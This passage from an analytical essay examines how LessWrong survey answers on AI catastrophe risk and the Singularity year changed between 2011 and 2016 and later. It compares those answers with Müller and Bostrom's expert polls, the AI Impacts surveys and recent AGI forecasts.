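or 1.5 points. Here 0.149 is AI's share across both years, and 1,185 is the number of 2012 respondents behind the published percentages. The observed gap is therefore about two standard errors (z = 2.0). Chance would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about 4% of the time.

That narrowly passes the usual 5% threshold, but the samples weren't independent, because roughly 500 people took both surveys. If most of them gave the same answer both times, the true standard error is a little below 1.5 points, which makes chance a slightly less likely explanation.

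AI's share could have fallen without anyone changing their mind, because most respondents in each year did not take the other year's survey. Suppose the same 90 of the 500 repeat respondents chose AI in both years. AI then got its other 90 votes in 2011 from 590 people (15.3%), and its other 70 votes in 2012 from 685 people (10.2%). That five-point difference between the people who dropped out and those who replaced them would explain the entire fall.

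There is some sign of such a difference. People who had followed the community since its days on Overcoming Bias made up 27.7% of respondents in 2011 and 22.4% in 2012, and the median time spent on LessWrong fell from 15 minutes a day to 10. Since more involved readers named AI more often, these changes would tend to lower AI's share of the votes. But the proportion who had read nearly all of the Sequences rose slightly, from 23.2% to 24.9%, so the 2012 group wasn't less involved by every measure. An analyst could use the 2012 public file to compare the votes of people who said they had taken an earlier survey with those of people who hadn't.

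The vote for an engineered pandemic changed more that year, rising from 17.8% to 23% (z = 3.0 by the same calculation).

Later editions suggest that the fall in AI's share was temporary, though the published percentages aren't quite comparable. Until 2014 they were shares of all respondents, including people who skipped the question, but in *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* they are shares of those who answered. The next table makes the years comparable by counting only votes for the eight listed disasters.

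| Share of votes for listed disasters | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 19.7% | 25.0% | 24.8% | 22.4% | 23.0% |
| Unfriendly AI | 18.3% | 14.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Nuclear war | 15.3% | 14.3% | 13.9% | 17.2% | 21.1% |

On this basis, AI gained nothing between 2014 and 2016, although the 2016 organisers reported a gain of one point. The rise in votes for nuclear war was real, but the organisers didn't know whether new respondents or world events had caused it.

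An engineered pandemic came first in all five years, and AI came second or third. If AI's true share had stayed the same, chance alone would produce at least this much variation about 9% of the time (again treating the samples as independent). The votes are therefore only weak evidence that concern about AI changed over the period.

### The Singularity year after the rewording

The median year rose from 2067 in 2009 to 2080 in 2011, and Yvain remarked that the Singularity had got later. The next published median, for 2013, was later still, but it probably came from a different question. The *2013 Census/Survey* draft began as a copy of the 2012 form, which had the new conditional wording. The 2016 question was also conditional, with an instruction to leave the answer blank if you thought a Singularity was so unlikely that you didn't even want to imagine it happening.

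The median date was nine years later in the 2013 survey than in the 2011 one. The new wording could have moved it either way, but the membership may also have changed, or people may have come to expect slower progress. The published medians don't show how much each contributed.

About 27% of respondents still gave no year for the Singularity in 2013, and 22% gave none in 2014. As before, a blank answer could mean several things. One person who took the 2016 survey skipped everything about "Singularities" because they thought the term wasn't defined well enough to discuss coherently, even for someone who accepted the idea of an intelligence explosion.

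Absurd answers still distorted the mean in 2013 but hardly affected the median. Some people filled the whole answer box with nines, which produced a mean of about 167 billion. When Yvain removed dates in the past and answers of more than four digits, the mean fell to 2150, but the median changed only from 2090 to 2089.

The 2016 organisers left such answers in and got a mean of 81 quadrillion. Dividing their published total by this mean gives 1,233 respondents. The total is almost exactly 10²⁰, so one person's entry must account for nearly all of it.

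The 2016 median of 2080 is ten years earlier than the 2014 figure, but this isn't strong evidence that expectations had changed. Many people round their answers to the decade (2100 was the most common answer in 2016), so a small change in who responds can move the median by ten years.

The 2016 respondents were also a different population. In *Lesswrong 2016 Survey* (2016), the organisers said they were particularly interested in the "LessWrong diaspora", people who had moved on to related sites, and asked readers to pass the survey on to less connected friends. One breakdown by community counted 837 people from Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander's blog, and only 354 from LessWrong. Not all of the 3,083 respondents answered the questions discussed here, and only 1,577 chose a most likely catastrophe.

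Later editions were much smaller. The 2017 survey drew about 300 responses and the 2020 survey 61. *2022 Survey Results* covers 186 people, of whom only 45 said they had taken an earlier LessWrong survey. With 186 respondents, a 15% share for AI would have a margin of error of about five points, more than the fall in that share between 2011 and 2012. *2023 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2024) reports 558 responses the next year, but part of the increase may have come from an experiment in advertising the survey in different places. *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) continued the series, which it described as only loosely annual.

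### Müller and Bostrom's expert polls

In November 2012, while Yvain's survey was open, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom started polling four groups about the future of AI. The first group was attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most of them did no technical work, and many were critical of claims that progress would be easy. The second was attendees of two Oxford conferences in December 2012 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broad, human-like abilities. The third was a Greek association of published AI researchers, and the fourth was the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

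In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" existing, assuming that science continued without major disruption. They coined the term for a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They avoided words like "singularity", which they thought people would associate with particular groups or opinions.

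| Group | Replies | Median year for a 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 6% |
| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 8% |
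| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 18% |

The overall figures depend heavily on who replied. The AGI group supplied 42% of the answers and had the earliest median, while the other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. The two conference groups had higher response rates, probably in part because they knew Müller and Bostrom, who had organised or hosted their events. These groups were also much more worried about catastrophe than the two technical groups. If all four groups had counted equally, the mean probability of existential catastrophe would have been 14%.

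Polling different experts, or asking them a slightly different question, could change the results far more. Müller and Bostrom also reproduce a poll from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College marking 50 years of AI research. Of 123 people asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and 41% chose "never". In Müller and Bostrom's own polls, only 4% chose "never" when asked by what year there would be a 50% chance of machines that could do most jobs. Simulating every aspect of intelligence is a harder test, but that may not account for the whole difference.

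The catastrophe question came much closer to a direct estimate of the danger from AI than anything in the LessWrong survey. Respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The two bad outcomes together averaged 31%.

Müller and Bostrom's 18% for existential catastrophe is not comparable with either LessWrong result. The 13.5% who named AI in 2012 is a share of respondents, not a probability. The 28.9% mean risk of catastrophe covered all causes, but only deaths before 2100. Müller and Bostrom set no deadline, and their category also included catastrophes that people would survive. Their question also assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist, so anyone who doubted that would have to lower their estimate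 to get an overall probability.

### Why human-level AI and the Singularity have different dates

The experts' date of 2040 and the LessWrong readers' date of 2080 are for different events, so they don't show that the experts expected faster progress. The experts' date is for a machine that does most jobs as well as a typical person. Such a machine hasn't far surpassed human intelligence, and it need not change the world abruptly. The Singularity might follow within months, after decades, or not at all.

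Müller and Bostrom also asked how likely machines would be to greatly surpass every human in most professions once high-level machine intelligence existed. The median answer was 10% for within two years and 75% for within 30 years. The most cited authors gave lower medians of 5% and 50%.

These answers allow a rough comparison. Someone who gave the overall median answer to every question would see a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040, a 90% chance by 2075, and a 75% chance of much stronger machines within 30 years after that intelligence arrives. If the length of this gap doesn't depend on when it starts, their median year for the much stronger machines could be anywhere from the early 2050s to about 2085. The chance is at least 50% by 2085 because their estimate for high-level machine intelligence passes two thirds in about 2055, and 75% of two thirds is 50%. The chance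 wouldn't reach 50% before the early 2050s even if every gap were as short as these answers allow. Since 2080 falls within this range, a LessWrong reader who gave that year for the Singularity might have agreed with this person on every question.

The 2016 LessWrong survey allows a similar comparison among its own respondents. The organisers asked when most people in the respondent's country would have trouble finding work because of automation. The median answer was 2050, 30 years before the median for the Singularity. About 1,050 people gave a year for automation and 1,233 for the Singularity, so the two groups weren't identical. Trouble finding work is also a different milestone from machines being able to do most jobs. Still, the typical respondent expected large effects on employment well before a Singularity.

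### Forecasts since then

Expert forecasts for human-level AI barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then became much earlier in 2023. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in each of those years. It also used the term "high-level machine intelligence", but defined it far more demandingly, requiring machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. Zvi's *AI Impacts Survey* notes that the date in the 2023 survey was 2047.

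The 2047 date is later than Müller and Bostrom's overall median of 2040, but it is for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is much harder than doing most jobs as well as a typical person. The later date therefore doesn't mean researchers had become more pessimistic about progress.

By late 2026, two founders of Google DeepMind were giving much earlier dates for AI that matches human abilities. Demis Hassabis expected AGI, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years (*"It's Soon"*, The Free Press Journal, October 2026). Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 (*Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*, Digg, November 2026). Legg uses that term for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can.

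These two people lead AI development at one company, so their views can't substitute for a poll of the field. Both forecasts are also about matching human abilities, but the survey asked when machines would far surpass human intelligence. Even if Minimal AGI arrives before 2028, that won't show whether a LessWrong reader who answered 2080 in 2012 was wrong.
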